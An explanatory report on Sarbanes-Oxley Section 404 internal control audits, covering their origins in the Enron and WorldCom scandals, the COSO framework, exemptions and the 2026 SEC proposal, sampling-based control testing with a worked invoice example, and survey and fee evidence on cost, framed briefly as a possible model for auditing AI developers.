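# Sarbanes-Oxley Internal Control Audits as a Model for Auditing AI Developers

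## What Section 404 requires and why Congress passed it

Section 404 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, a US law, requires managers of public companies to assess each year the internal controls meant to keep serious errors out of their financial statements. Many companies must also pay an outside auditor to examine those controls. Congress passed it after the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom, and businesses, investors and regulators have argued about it ever since. In a White House accord of September 2026, six AI companies promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, which is close to what Sarbanes-Oxley requires for corporate accounts. The Act's record in accounting is the best evidence available on whether a similar arrangement could work for AI.

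### Two kinds of audit

A company that sells shares to the public must publish accounts showing what it earned, owns and owes. Its managers prepare these accounts and often have reasons to make the figures look good, so the law requires an independent accounting firm to audit them. The auditor checks the figures for a period that has already ended and gives an opinion on whether they are fair in all material respects. It writes to the bank to confirm the cash balance, watches staff count the stock, traces a sample of recorded sales back to contracts and deliveries, and questions the estimates.

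An internal control is a process that a company runs to make a stated result reasonably likely. For example, a company might require a second person to approve each large payment, or set up its accounting software so that the employee who adds new suppliers cannot also pay them. The controls meant to keep published accounts free of material error are called internal control over financial reporting. A control audit examines these processes rather than the numbers in the accounts. The auditor checks whether each important control would work if people followed it (its design) and whether they did follow it (its operating effectiveness).

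A company can receive a clean opinion on its accounts while its controls are ineffective, and vice versa, as Cunningham (2025) pointed out in *Reassessing Sarbanes-Oxley*, his testimony to a House subcommittee as director of a corporate governance center at the University of Delaware. For example, if nobody at a company reviews the sales entries, the auditor may find three errors and have the company correct them before publication. The accounts are then right, but the control is still missing. A well-run control can also miss a kind of transaction that nobody had foreseen. Cunningham concludes that effective control is neither necessary nor sufficient for accurate accounts. That is logically correct, but the legal standard for controls is only "reasonable assurance", so his conclusion does not settle whether better controls make accurate accounts more likely.

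An ordinary audit of a company's accounts already covers some of what Section 404(b) requires. *Enhancement of Emerging Growth Company Accommodations and Simplification of Filer Status* (2026), a rule proposal from the Securities and Exchange Commission, the federal regulator of public companies, describes what such an audit involves. The auditor must understand the controls, evaluate the design of the relevant ones and establish that they exist. Testing whether they operate is optional. An auditor who finds serious flaws reports them in writing to management and the board's audit committee. Section 404(b) also requires the auditor to test systematically whether controls operate and to publish an opinion on them.

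### Enron, WorldCom and Arthur Andersen

Enron, a Houston energy trader, moved debts and failing investments into partnerships that it left off its balance sheet. Its chief financial officer ran some of these partnerships and profited from them, after the board waived the company's conflict-of-interest rules for him. Enron went bankrupt in December 2001.

Enron's auditor was Arthur Andersen, then one of the five largest accounting firms in the world. In 2000 Enron paid Andersen about $25 million for the audit and about $27 million for other services. Andersen had also taken over much of Enron's internal auditing, so it was partly checking its own work. Andersen staff destroyed Enron documents as the SEC's inquiry began. A jury convicted the firm of obstruction of justice in June 2002, and it collapsed. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005 because the trial judge had instructed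 the jury incorrectly, but by then the firm had lost its clients and nearly all its staff.

WorldCom, a telephone company, was another Andersen client. In June 2002 it announced that it had recorded $3.8 billion of ordinary operating costs as long-lived assets, which made losses look like profits. The total later reached about $11 billion. WorldCom's internal auditors found the entries, which Andersen had missed. Senior finance executives had ordered the false entries. Requiring a second person to approve an entry gives little protection when that person is following the same orders.

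Congress acted within weeks of the WorldCom announcement. The Senate passed the final bill 99 to 0 and the House 423 to 3, and President George W. Bush signed it on July 30, 2002. Cunningham regards this as a panic that cut short a better process. During the 1990s the SEC had campaigned against manipulated earnings, and a 1999 committee report had led the stock exchanges to require independent, financially literate audit committees. He argues that Congress replaced these measured steps with one regime for companies of every size. But Enron had the recommended kind of audit committee, at least on paper, chaired by an accounting professor who had been dean of Stanford's business school.

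The idea of auditing controls predated the scandals. Federal law had required public companies to maintain internal accounting controls since 1977, and since 1991 it had required larger banks to report on their controls and have an auditor attest to the report. Sarbanes-Oxley extended the bank model to public companies in general.

### How the parts of the Act work together

Section 302 of the Act requires the chief executive and the chief financial officer to personally certify every annual and quarterly report. They must state that to their knowledge the report contains no material falsehood or omission, that they are responsible for the company's internal controls and have evaluated them, and that they have told the auditor and the audit committee about significant flaws in the controls and any fraud by people with an important role in them. Section 906 attaches criminal penalties to a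 similar certification. An executive who knowingly certifies a report that does not comply faces up to 10 years in prison and a $1 million fine, or up to 20 years and $5 million if the act is willful. These certifications make it harder for an executive accused of fraud to claim ignorance of what the finance department was doing.

Section 404(a) adds a yearly public report to the general duty to have controls. In it, management states that it is responsible for internal control over financial reporting and assesses whether the controls were effective on the last day of the fiscal year. The SEC notes that a serious flaw that a company finds and fixes within the year may therefore never appear in the report.

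Section 404(b) requires the outside accounting firm that audits a company's accounts to also attest to, and report on, management's assessment of the company's internal controls. In practice the firm now gives its own opinion on the controls, under a 2007 standard that replaced a more demanding one from 2004. The company pays the firm for both audits. Congress kept this arrangement and tried to limit the resulting conflict of interest in other ways.

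Section 301 of Sarbanes-Oxley moved the decision to hire the auditor from management to the audit committee, the committee of the board of directors that oversees the company's accounting and audits. The committee also sets the auditor's pay and supervises its work. Every member must be independent, which means they may not accept consulting or advisory fees from the company or be affiliated with it. The committee must have a channel for employees to raise accounting concerns anonymously, and it can hire its own advisers at the company's expense.

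The Act also limits the other services an auditor may sell to a company it audits. It forbids bookkeeping, the design of financial information systems, valuations and outsourced internal audit, among others, and requires the audit committee to approve permitted services in advance. Andersen's arrangement with Enron would be illegal today. Cunningham observes that the accounting firms suffered little, because the Act created new and very lucrative work to replace what they lost. Section 303 forbids officers and directors from coercing, manipulating or fraudulently misleading an auditor in order to make the accounts misleading.

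Last, Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to oversee auditors. Until 2002, the accounting profession had largely regulated itself, with firms reviewing one another's work. The PCAOB now registers the firms that audit public companies, sets their auditing standards, inspects samples of their work and disciplines them. It is a private nonprofit corporation funded mostly by fees on public companies. The SEC appoints its members and approves its budget and standards. According to a former board member writing for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, the PCAOB oversees roughly 1,500 audit firms, and in 2024 it inspected 232 of them and looked at 930 audits.

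### What counts as a failure

The key term in a control audit is *material weakness*. This is a flaw, or a combination of flaws, in internal control over financial reporting that creates a reasonable possibility that the controls will fail to prevent or catch in time a material misstatement in the company's annual or interim accounts. A misstatement is an error or falsehood in the accounts, and it is material if a reasonable investor would consider it important. To count as a "reasonable possibility," the chance only has to be more than remote. Management may not call the company's controls effective if there is even one material weakness at year-end.

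A company can have a material weakness even if its accounts contain no errors. For example, a company with a yearly profit of $100 million might sign $20 million of contracts on unusual terms and have nobody qualified to check how its accounts treat them. Every entry this year may be correct, but an error could be large and no control would stop it. A less serious flaw that still deserves the attention of those overseeing the accounts is a "significant deficiency", which the auditor reports to the audit committee but not in the published opinion. A restatement is a company's formal correction of an error in accounts it has already published.

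To judge controls effective or ineffective, one needs criteria. The SEC requires management to use a recognized framework, without prescribing one, and most US companies use the framework of COSO, the Committee of Sponsoring Organizations of the Treadway Commission. Five associations of accountants, auditors and finance executives set COSO up in 1985 to study fraudulent reporting. It published its framework in 1992 and revised it in 2013. The framework divides internal control into five components:

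- The control environment is the company's general attitude to honesty and competence: whether the board supervises management, who answers for what, how executives react to bad news.
- Risk assessment means working out where the accounts could go wrong, through fraud as well as error, and noticing when a new product or an acquisition changes the answer.
- Control activities are the approvals, reconciliations and software restrictions that most people picture when they hear the word "control".
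- Information and communication covers whether the people who operate the controls get the data they need, and whether problems travel upward.
- Monitoring activities are the checks on the other four, for instance by internal auditors, and the repair of whatever they find.

All five components of the COSO framework must be present and working together, so a company cannot make up for a missing one with extra effort on another. Enron's troubles lay largely in the first component, the control environment, which is also the hardest to test by sampling documents. The framework covers a company's operations, legal compliance and reporting, but Section 404 applies it only to financial reporting.

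### Who is exempt

Section 404(a) covers nearly all public companies, although it excludes registered investment funds and issuers of asset-backed securities. Section 404(b) covers far fewer. The SEC repeatedly postponed it for the smallest companies between 2003 and 2009, and Congress then exempted them permanently, so they never had to comply. Most of the exemptions depend on a company's public float, the market value of the shares that outsiders hold.

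| Step | Companies it releases from the control audit |
|---|---|
| Dodd-Frank Act, 2010 | Companies below the SEC's "accelerated filer" line, in general those with a float under $75 million |
| JOBS Act, 2012 | "Emerging growth companies", for up to five years after listing, unless they pass limits on revenue (now $1.235 billion), debt or float ($700 million) |
| SEC rule, 2020 | Companies with revenue under $100 million and a float under $700 million |
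| SEC proposal, May 2026 | Companies with a float under $2 billion, and every company in its first five years of public reporting |

Even before the latest proposal, only a minority of companies had to have a control audit, though they held nearly all the market's value. The SEC's figures imply that about 2,700 of the 5,976 companies that filed on domestic forms in 2024 needed one. The proposal would exempt 1,596 of them, about 60 percent. The companies still covered would account for about 93.5 percent of total public float. The exempted companies would still have to give shareholders audited financial statements and management's own assessment of controls.

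### The regime in late 2026

The comment period on this proposal closed in July 2026, and the SEC had not adopted a final rule by the end of October.

In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have abolished the PCAOB and moved its duties to the SEC, but the Senate dropped the provision after its parliamentarian ruled that it did not belong in a budget bill. The former board member writing for the Cato Institute still favors the move. She argues that the board is not accountable enough, because it can levy fees on more than 8,400 companies without asking Congress for money, its budget grew by 40 percent between 2022 and 2025, and one person serves as both chair and chief executive. The SEC approved each of those budgets, however, so the growth reflects the SEC's supervision as much as the board's design. Opponents of a merger pointed out that the SEC might have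 had to renegotiate the agreements that let the PCAOB inspect audit firms abroad, including in China.

A new board is meanwhile changing the PCAOB from within. In December 2025, the previous board had already cut the 2026 budget by 9 percent. The new chair, Demetrios Logothetis, told a conference in June that the board had to evolve over the next three to five years or it could find itself "becoming obsolete", according to Bloomberg Law's *Audit Board Must Evolve or Risk Becoming Obsolete, Chair Warns* (2026). The board has also reopened the standard on how audit firms control the quality of their work. It proposed rescinding parts of the 2024 version, including a requirement that the largest firms have an outside expert evaluate their quality control systems, according to Law360's *PCAOB Eyes Rollbacks Of Biden-Era Quality Control Rules*. The SEC approved an amended standard on November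 2, effective December 15, according to Bramwell's *SEC Approval of QC 1000 Amendments a 'Significant Milestone for the PCAOB'* (2026).

The New York Stock Exchange wants to loosen a related rule. It requires listed companies to have an internal audit function, staff who test the company's controls and report to the audit committee. It has given newly listed companies a year to set one up, and its proposal would allow up to five. The Institute of Internal Auditors asked the SEC to reject the plan (Cohn, 2026, *IIA urges SEC to reject NYSE audit proposal*), and Chambers (2026), in *NYSE internal audit requirement*, called five years too long. Both speak for the internal audit profession, though WorldCom is a strong example in their favor. If the exchange's plan and the SEC's both took effect, a newly listed company of any size could spend five years with no internal auditors and no control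 audit.

### The case for loosening and the case against

The first argument for loosening the requirement is cost. Much of the cost of a control audit is fixed, so it burdens small companies most. The SEC links such burdens to the fall in the number of companies filing on domestic forms, from 6,996 in 2004 to 5,976 in 2024, and expects more companies to go public and stay public under lighter rules. Investors would then have information about more of the economy, even if the information about each company were a little less clear. The SEC accepts that some benefits of the control audit would probably disappear, but judges the tradeoff worthwhile.

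Cunningham makes a different argument, which would apply even if control audits were cheap. He believes that companies now design controls to be easy to audit, whether or not they work well, and that documenting them takes time away from hard accounting judgments. He would rely more on executives' certifications and board oversight, reasoning that executives commit fraud and auditors seldom do. But that reasoning can also support outside audits. An executive who falsifies the accounts will sign the certification too, and Congress wanted an outside examiner for that case.

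Opponents of the SEC's plan focus on its breadth. Georgiev (2026), a University of Miami law professor who favors simpler categories, identified companies that would be exempt from the audit requirement only because they have been reporting for less than five years. They include GE Vernova, a power equipment business spun off from General Electric, with a float of $144 billion and about 75,000 employees, and Reddit, with a float of $21 billion. Both already undergo a control audit every year. The goal of relieving small companies cannot explain why these two would be exempt, and the SEC itself asked in the proposal whether the very largest newly public companies need five years.

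The Americans for Financial Reform Education Fund (AFREF 2026), an advocacy group for stricter financial rules, argues that Sarbanes-Oxley gives the SEC no general power to grant exemptions. Congress exempted companies that are neither accelerated nor large accelerated filers, and the SEC now proposes to redefine those terms so that four in five companies would be exempt. The statute does leave the definitions to the SEC, which also changed them in 2020 to exempt more companies, though much smaller ones. AFREF also calls the $2 billion threshold arbitrary, because adjusting the old threshold for inflation would give $1.15 billion, while adjusting it for growth in the S&P 500 share index would give $3.85 billion. This criticism goes too far, because the SEC explains that it chose $2 billion to restore roughly the coverage of 2005, when the top category held about 18 percent of companies and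 nearly 95 percent of market value.

Audit firms have a financial interest in the outcome. *SEC audit rule rollback puts $400m in accounting fees at risk* (Umesh, 2026) relays a Financial Times report that the firms were trying to protect more than $400 million in fees. The Center for Audit Quality represents those firms, and its *ICFR's Role in the Public Company Accountability Framework* ties strong controls to investors' trust in US markets.

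The weakest part of the case for loosening regulation is the claim that it has reduced the number of public companies. The SEC cites studies on both sides, and some attribute the decline to mergers and the growth of private capital. The SEC also concedes that much of the research on the control audit dates from the first years of Section 404. Auditing standards, software and experience have changed since then, so the audit's added cost and added benefit may both be smaller now than those studies found.

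## How an auditor tests internal controls

The PCAOB's *AS 2201* sets the standard for the control audit. The auditor works from the top down, starting with the company as a whole, then moving to the accounts where a serious error could arise, and finally to the controls that should stop such an error. The auditor judges those controls by the same criteria that management uses, usually the COSO framework.

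Suppose a manufacturer has a pre-tax profit of $100 million and spends $40 million a year on outside services such as repairs and consulting, through 800 large invoices that average $50,000. After a department manager accepts an invoice, a second manager must approve it before the company pays. The second manager checks that the company received the service, that the price matches the contract, and that the bookkeeper charged the cost to the right account and year.

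The auditor first decides how large an error would have to be to matter, and uses the same figure for the audits of the controls and the accounts. Here the auditor chooses $5 million, or 5 percent of pre-tax profit. The SEC's *Staff Accounting Bulletin No. 99* (1999) accepts a 5 percent rule of thumb as a first step but warns against relying on it alone. If analysts expected a profit of $99 million and the true figure was $98 million, a $2 million error would hide the shortfall, and investors might well consider it important. A small error can also matter if it turns a loss into a profit, triggers an executive's bonus or conceals an illegal payment.

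### From the whole company to one invoice

Some controls cover the whole company. The auditor must evaluate the control environment, including whether top managers act with integrity and whether the board or its audit committee understands its oversight role. The auditor must also evaluate the closing process, in which staff total the ledgers, make adjustments and draft the financial statements. Most of that work happens after the year ends, so the auditor usually has to test it then.

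These company-wide controls vary in precision. A code of conduct makes errors a little less likely everywhere but will not catch any particular one. A monthly comparison of spending with the budget might catch a large error in a single department. The invented company's finance chief makes this comparison for each of its ten departments. If a company-wide control is precise enough to address a risk by itself, the auditor does not need to test other controls over that risk.

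Next, the auditor identifies the accounts that could contain a material error and asks what could go wrong in each. At this stage the auditor ignores the company's controls, because the aim is to find out where the company needs them. Service costs are eight times the materiality figure, so they qualify. A supplier might bill for work that nobody did, or charge too much. The bookkeeper might record a repair as a long-lived asset, which would spread its cost over later years and inflate this year's profit. Or the company might misplace a bill and never record it.

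The second approval addresses all of these risks except the last, because an invoice that nobody enters never reaches the second manager. The auditor needs to test a different control for missing invoices, using a different sample. The PCAOB's sampling standard, *AS 2315*, explains that an auditor cannot find omitted items by sampling recorded ones. One remedy is to search payments made after year-end for invoices that belonged to the year just ended.

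The auditor then selects the controls to test. The auditor need not test every control over a risk, or two controls that do the same job. To check that the chosen controls are at the right points, the auditor usually performs a walkthrough, which follows one transaction from its origin to the company's financial records using the same documents and software as the staff. At each important step, the auditor asks employees what the procedure requires of them. Useful questions also cover situations other than the invoice being followed, such as what happens when the second manager is away.

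### Testing design and operation

To test a control's design, the auditor asks whether it would prevent or catch a material error if competent people with enough authority followed it. The second approval would fail this test if the second manager were too junior to refuse the first manager. It might also fail if a department could split a large invoice into several small ones that need no second approval. A walkthrough is normally enough to judge design.

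Testing a control's operation takes more work. The PCAOB ranks the methods by the strength of the evidence they ordinarily produce. The weakest is to ask the second manager whether she approves every large invoice, and an answer alone is never enough to conclude that a control works. Watching her do it is better, and inspecting past invoices for her signature is better still. The strongest method is to repeat her check by comparing the invoice with the contract and the record of the work, because a signature alone doesn't show that the invoice should have been approved.

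Tests spread over many months give more evidence than tests from a single week, and tests close to year-end give better evidence about the date the opinion covers. An auditor who tests in September must find out whether anything changed by December 31. The auditor should also vary the timing and type of tests from year to year so that staff cannot predict them. Internal auditors may do some of the testing if they are competent and objective, but outside auditors must do more of it themselves as the risk rises.

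Automated controls need less repeated testing than manual ones. If payment software blocks any payment that lacks two approvals, it does so just as reliably when staff are busy. Once the auditor has confirmed that the software works, later audits can concentrate on whether anyone has changed it and who is able to.

### What a sample can show

The auditor picks some of the 800 approvals at random and draws a conclusion about the rest. The auditor can use simple probability to work out how strong that conclusion can be.

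Suppose a share *p* of the invoices lack the second approval. A randomly chosen invoice has the approval with probability 1 − *p*, and all *n* invoices in a random sample have it with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. The auditor wants to know how high *p* could be before a sample with no missing approvals became unlikely. If "unlikely" means a 10 percent chance, the auditor solves (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.1, which gives *p* = 1 − 0.1^(1/*n*). This is the 90 percent upper bound on the failure rate after *n* tests with no failures.

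If an auditor tests a control 25 times and finds no failures, the upper bound on its failure rate is 8.8 percent at 90 percent confidence. A control that failed that often would still pass all 25 tests about one time in ten. With 60 tests and no failures, the bound falls to 3.8 percent.

Christensen, Elder and Glover (2015), in *Insights into Large Audit Firm Sampling Policies*, surveyed the national offices of six large audit firms. Most wanted 90 to 95 percent confidence that the failure rate was below a limit of 5 to 10 percent, and they usually assumed the sample would contain no failures. Those choices lead to samples of 22 to 59 items.

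Auditors test far fewer cases when a control operates less often. In 2023 the Financial Reporting Council (FRC), the UK's audit regulator, compared the methods of seven firms with each other and with the numbers that the American accountants' professional body suggests. The table shows the numbers for quarterly, monthly and weekly controls from the FRC's *Thematic Review Audit Sampling*, along with the bound calculated from the formula.

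| How often the control operates | Number of tests | Upper bound on the failure rate if no test fails |
|---|---|---|
| Quarterly | 2 | 68% |
| Monthly | 2 to 4 | 68% to 44% |
| Weekly | 5 to 9 | 37% to 23% |
| Many times a day | 25 | 8.8% |
| Many times a day | 60 | 3.8% |

The formula assumes a large number of cases, so it slightly overstates the uncertainty for a control that operates only four times a year. An auditor who cares only about those four occasions can count the possibilities directly. If the control failed on two of them, an auditor who tested two at random would have a one-in-six chance of picking the two on which it worked. Two clean tests therefore cannot rule out, with 90 percent confidence, that the control failed half the time.

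Sampling gives an auditor good evidence about routine approvals but poor evidence about rare decisions. If a company buys one competitor in a year, the auditor can't use a sample to learn how reliably it values acquisitions, and has to study that one valuation in detail and judge whether the reasoning was sound. An auditor would face the same difficulty with an AI developer that decides three or four times a year whether a new model is safe to release.

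Sampling also generally does not apply to controls that leave no written trace or that consist mainly of assigning two duties to different people.

### One missing approval

The auditor of the invented company tests 25 invoices and is willing to accept a failure rate of up to 10 percent. All the invoices have the second approval except one, for $48,000 of roof repairs. The payment may still have been proper, since the second manager could have agreed by telephone, but the auditor counts the invoice as a failure of the control.

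That single failure raises the upper bound from 8.8 to 14.7 percent, so the control fails its test. These figures come from McGraw Hill's *Sample Evaluation Table for 5 Percent Risk of Overreliance*, which also covers the 10 percent risk used here. A control can be effective without being perfect, but an auditor who wants to allow for one failure needs a larger sample from the start. The FRC found two firms that do this; they run 40 tests instead of 25.

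Firms differ on what to do next. Two firms that Christensen and colleagues surveyed let the auditor double the sample if that seems worthwhile. If the next 25 invoices are all approved, the result is one failure in 50, the bound drops to 7.6 percent, and the control passes. Doubling the sample weakens the test only slightly. A control that failed 10 percent of the time would pass the original test about 7 percent of the time and the extended one about 9 percent. Another firm seldom extends its samples, because it expects to find more failures. The auditor can also look for a second control over the same risk, or accept that the control is ineffective and check the accounts more thoroughly.

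The auditor should decide whether to test more invoices based on why the control failed. In this case the second manager was on leave, nobody had taken over her duties, and the payment software released the money anyway. The same thing could happen whenever she is away, so the control's design is flawed and testing another 25 invoices would add little.

The auditor must now judge whether the flaw is a material weakness, which depends on how likely a misstatement is and how large it could be. *A Framework for Evaluating Process/Transaction-Level Exceptions and Deficiencies* (2004), by nine accounting firms and a professor of accounting, gives a method for estimating the size. It was written for the earlier auditing standard, and the current one does not require it, but the arithmetic is still helpful. The auditor multiplies the amount exposed to the flaw by the upper bound on the failure rate.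 Here $40 million times 14.7 percent is $5.9 million, which is more than the $5 million that counts as material. If the auditor had found one missing approval in a sample of 60 invoices, the bound would have been 6.4 percent and the result $2.6 million. A single failure gives a higher bound in a smaller sample because the smaller sample is weaker evidence that the failure rate is low.

The $5.9 million is an estimate of payments made without a second approval, most of which will be correct. If one in ten were wrong, the error would be about $0.6 million. This reasoning works for honest mistakes but not for fraud, because a dishonest bookkeeper who knows about the gap can save false invoices for the weeks when the second manager is away. The auditor therefore considers how easily someone could exploit the flaw, and need not put a percentage on the likelihood. If the bookkeeper can also add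 new suppliers to the system, the two flaws together may be a material weakness even if neither would be one alone.

Another control, the finance chief's monthly budget comparison, may limit the damage, but only if it is precise enough to catch a material error. Suppose the finance chief investigates every department whose service spending differs from its budget by more than $30,000 in a month. Errors just below that limit in all ten departments and all twelve months would add up to $3.6 million, so the comparison should catch an error of $5 million. If the limit were $100,000, errors of up to $12 million could go unnoticed, and the comparison would be of little use. The auditor has to test this control too before relying on it, and should ask where the budget figures came from, since an inflated budget would hide inflated spending.

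With the stricter comparison, the flaw is probably only a significant deficiency and stays out of the published opinion. The nine firms presumed that a flaw was more than minor if it could cause an error of at least a fifth of the material amount, here $1 million. With the looser comparison, or none, the auditor would probably find a material weakness. The auditor also asks whether prudent officials would be satisfied with this degree of assurance in their own affairs.

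Suppose the auditor reads the roofing contract, inspects the roof and finds that the $48,000 was correct, as were the other 24 invoices. The company could still have a material weakness, and the auditor may not infer from correct figures that a control works.

If the auditor finds a material misstatement that the company's own controls would have missed, the PCAOB treats it as an indicator of a material weakness in those controls. Other indicators are a restatement to correct a material error, ineffective oversight by the audit committee, and fraud of any size by senior management.

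The company may have time to repair the flaw. If it changes the software in September to block every payment that lacks a second approval, the auditor can test the new control over the remaining months. If the control works and has run for long enough, the auditor can give a favorable opinion on controls as of December 31. But the company processed the invoices from January to August under the old arrangement, and the auditor has to take that into account when auditing the year's accounts.

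### One auditor, two audits

The PCAOB requires auditors to integrate the control audit with the audit of the accounts. The same firm must lead both audits, and it plans its tests to serve both. It can check the same invoice for the second approval and for the correct amount, if the sample is large enough for each check.

Good controls reduce the amount of direct checking that the auditor needs. The PCAOB illustrates this with a simple model. The risk that a material error survives the whole process is the product of four risks:

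- that the error arises in the first place
- that the company's controls miss it
- that the auditor's broad comparisons, such as this year's costs against last year's, miss it
- that the auditor's direct tests of individual items miss it

Suppose the auditor wants a 5 percent overall risk of an error going undetected, assumes that an error will arise and makes no broad comparisons. The auditor can then accept direct tests that would miss the error 5 percent of the time if the controls are worthless, 10 percent if the controls would miss it half the time, and 50 percent if the controls would miss it only 10 percent of the time.

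These percentages determine how many invoices the auditor examines at the invented company. Suppose $5 million of the $40 million in service costs is false, and the auditor picks dollars at random and examines the invoice each one belongs to. Each pick has a one-in-eight chance of landing on a false invoice. The auditor needs 23 picks to bring the chance of finding no false invoice below 5 percent, but only six to bring it below 50 percent.

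The PCAOB offers this model as a planning aid and does not expect auditors to apply it mechanically. Multiplying the risks assumes that they are independent, but a chief financial officer who sets out to deceive may defeat several safeguards at once. Auditors must still do some direct testing of every important part of the accounts, whatever they think of the controls.

If the direct tests uncover wrong amounts, payments to an executive's relatives, or estimates that all favor management, the auditor must also reconsider whether the controls are effective. Someone who audited only the controls would see that the figures had been approved but might never learn that they were false.

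### What the opinion covers

At the end, the auditor gives an opinion on whether the controls behind the accounts were effective, in all material respects, on the last day of the company's fiscal year. A single material weakness requires an adverse opinion, and the auditor must identify the weakness in the report and state whether it affected the opinion on the accounts. If the company restricts the auditor's work, or if managers refuse to confirm in writing that they have disclosed the flaws they know of, the auditor must decline to give an opinion or resign.

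A favorable opinion offers reasonable assurance, which the PCAOB distinguishes from absolute assurance. The opinion applies to the controls as a whole, and the auditor does not need enough evidence to vouch for each one. It applies to a single date, and the report must warn readers that controls may deteriorate later. The auditor does not have to search for flaws less serious than a material weakness, so the report must not state that there were none.

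The opinion also does not cover most of what makes a company succeed or fail. The invented manufacturer could have poor products and a poor strategy and still receive a favorable opinion, as long as its controls over the accounts were effective. The auditor does not assess controls over management's written discussion of the business, which appears in the same annual report.

A favorable opinion does not rule out fraud. The PCAOB acknowledges in its standard that people can get around controls through collusion or "improper management override", and that safeguards can reduce this risk but not eliminate it. The auditor has to evaluate the controls meant to limit that risk, which may include checks on unusual transactions, dealings with related parties, major estimates and the pressures on managers to reach their targets.

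The two approvals at the invented company would give little protection against its finance chief. Suppose he wants another $6 million of profit and orders both managers to approve repairs as new equipment. Every invoice then has both signatures, and an auditor who looks only for signatures will find nothing wrong. If the false entries are spread over 120 of the 800 invoices, a random sample of 25 has about a 98 percent chance of including at least one, so an auditor who reads the contracts has a good chance of discovering the scheme. But he could instead move the $6 million with a single ledger entry after the year has closed. No sample of invoices would reveal that, so the auditor would have to examine the late entries themselves.

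## What the audits cost, from surveys and fee records

Public companies disclose the total they pay their auditor, but they do not have to disclose how much of it is for the control audit. Often nobody knows the exact amount, because one firm audits the controls and the financial statements together. Researchers therefore either ask executives for an estimate or look at how total fees change when a company becomes subject to the control audit requirement.

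### The forecast and the first bills

The SEC made the first official cost estimate in *Management's Report on Internal Control Over Financial Reporting* (2003), the rule that put Section 404 into effect. It expected management's own assessment to cost the average company about $91,000 a year, not including the outside auditor's fee.

Financial Executives International (FEI), an association of senior finance officers, surveyed its members in March 2005. The 217 companies that responded reported an average first-year cost of $4.36 million, of which about $1.3 million went to the auditor. Even without the auditor's fee, this was more than 30 times the SEC's forecast. Part of the gap reflects company size, because these companies had average revenues of about $5 billion and the forecast was an average for all public companies. But the forecast was still far too low, since the SEC's later survey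 of much smaller companies found first-year costs of about $750,000, most of it for staff and consultants.

### The SEC's survey of 2009

For that survey, the SEC (2009) invited every company with experience with Section 404 to answer questions online. About 35 percent responded, compared with about 5 percent in earlier surveys. The SEC wanted to know whether its 2007 reforms, which gave managers new guidance and auditors a less demanding standard, had reduced costs. The table shows the results for companies that had a control audit.

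| Cost | Average in the last year before the reforms | Average in the first year after | Median in the first year after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff time | $1,533,000 | $1,347,000 | $436,000 |
| Control audit's share of the audit fee | $821,000 | $652,000 | $311,000 |
| Consultants and other outside vendors | $438,000 | $311,000 | $90,000 |
| Software, travel and other items | $162,000 | $138,000 | $30,000 |
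| Total | $2,866,000 | $2,330,000 | $1,038,000 |

The rows do not add up to the totals because not every company answered every question. The averages are more than twice the medians because a few very large companies spent far more than the rest.

Staff time is the largest item, but its dollar value depends on the assumed hourly rate. The SEC multiplied the reported hours, which averaged 11,131 after the reforms, by $121, a rate for junior accountants. At the $50 rate FEI used, the same hours would cost about $557,000. The two surveys found similar hours. Companies with a float above $75 million reported about 10,900 hours to the SEC, and FEI's members reported 11,100 in 2008.

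Survey respondents attributed about half of their Section 404 costs to the outside audit and half to management's own assessment. An exemption from the outside audit requirement, Section 404(b), therefore saves a company about half of those costs.

The average total cost fell by 19 percent after the reforms, but companies had also gained a year of practice. To separate the two effects, the SEC looked at companies in their first year of control audits with a float of $50 million to $150 million. Their average total cost was $755,000 before the reforms and $760,000 after. The control audit's portion of the fee fell from $228,000 to $161,000, while spending on staff time appeared to rise. Published fees also suggest that the audit became cheaper. Kinney and Shepardson, whose 2009 working paper the SEC cites, found that audit fees rose on average by 91 percent for companies that had their first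 control audit in 2006 and by 54 percent for those that had it in 2007. The reforms probably reduced auditors' fees, but much of the fall in total cost seems to have come from experience.

### Fee records from 2025 and 2026

In *Sarbanes-Oxley Act* (2025), the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal programs for Congress, used published fees instead of executives' estimates. It identified 539 companies that had lost their exemption from the control audit between 2020 and 2022. It then drew a random sample of 102 US companies from this group and obtained fees for 98. In the year a company lost its exemption, its total audit fee rose by a median of $219,000, or 13 percent.

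Some of that increase would have happened anyway, since companies usually lose the exemption by growing. The median fee had risen by $80,000 the year before and rose by another $47,000 the year after. If those increases reflect normal growth, the control audit added roughly $140,000 to $170,000. However, some companies pay their auditor for trial tests before the requirement takes effect, so the control audit may account for part of the earlier $80,000. In a regression that adjusted for revenue, GAO estimated that fees were 19 percent higher without the exemption. GAO warns that the sample is too small to represent all public companies.

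Other estimates are similar. In its 2026 proposal, the SEC cites its own 2019 estimate of $210,000 a year and a 2017 study by Chaplinsky, Hanley and Moon that found about $100,000 in extra audit fees. Chaplinsky and colleagues put the upper limit of a company's annual saving at $759,000, based on the 2009 survey. But that is the whole first-year cost of Section 404, including management's own assessment, which exempt companies must still carry out.

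The most recent figure comes from the SEC's proposal. Umesh described $400 million in fees as at risk, or about $250,000 for each of the 1,596 companies losing the requirement. These companies are larger on average than those GAO studied, so one would expect a somewhat higher figure.

It is less clear whether control audits are becoming more expensive. A member of one company's audit committee told GAO that auditors spent 3,000 hours testing the company's controls in 2012 and 8,000 in 2024, and that the audit fee rose from about $900,000 to $3 million. The member blamed the PCAOB's demands. PCAOB officials replied that the standard had not changed since 2007 and that they had inspected audits the same way throughout. Annual surveys by Protiviti, a consulting firm that sells compliance services, found that companies' internal costs were roughly flat from 2016 to 2023.

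### Why small companies and first years cost more

Much of the cost does not depend on a company's size. An auditor learns about as much from testing 25 approvals at a company that processed 800 invoices as at one that processed 80,000. Small companies, like large ones, need a closing process, software access controls and someone to document them. Costs rise more with complexity than with revenue. In Protiviti's 2023 survey, which GAO cites, companies with revenue of $1 billion to $10 billion spent $1 million to $1.3 million internally, and those with more than $10 billion spent only about $1.8 million. Companies with one location averaged about $700,000, and those with ten or more averaged $1.6 million.

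As a result, small companies bear the heaviest burden relative to their size. In the SEC's 2009 survey, companies with a float of $50 million to $150 million spent 0.79 percent of their assets on Section 404 in the first year, while those above $700 million spent 0.14 percent. GAO reached the same conclusion from earlier research.

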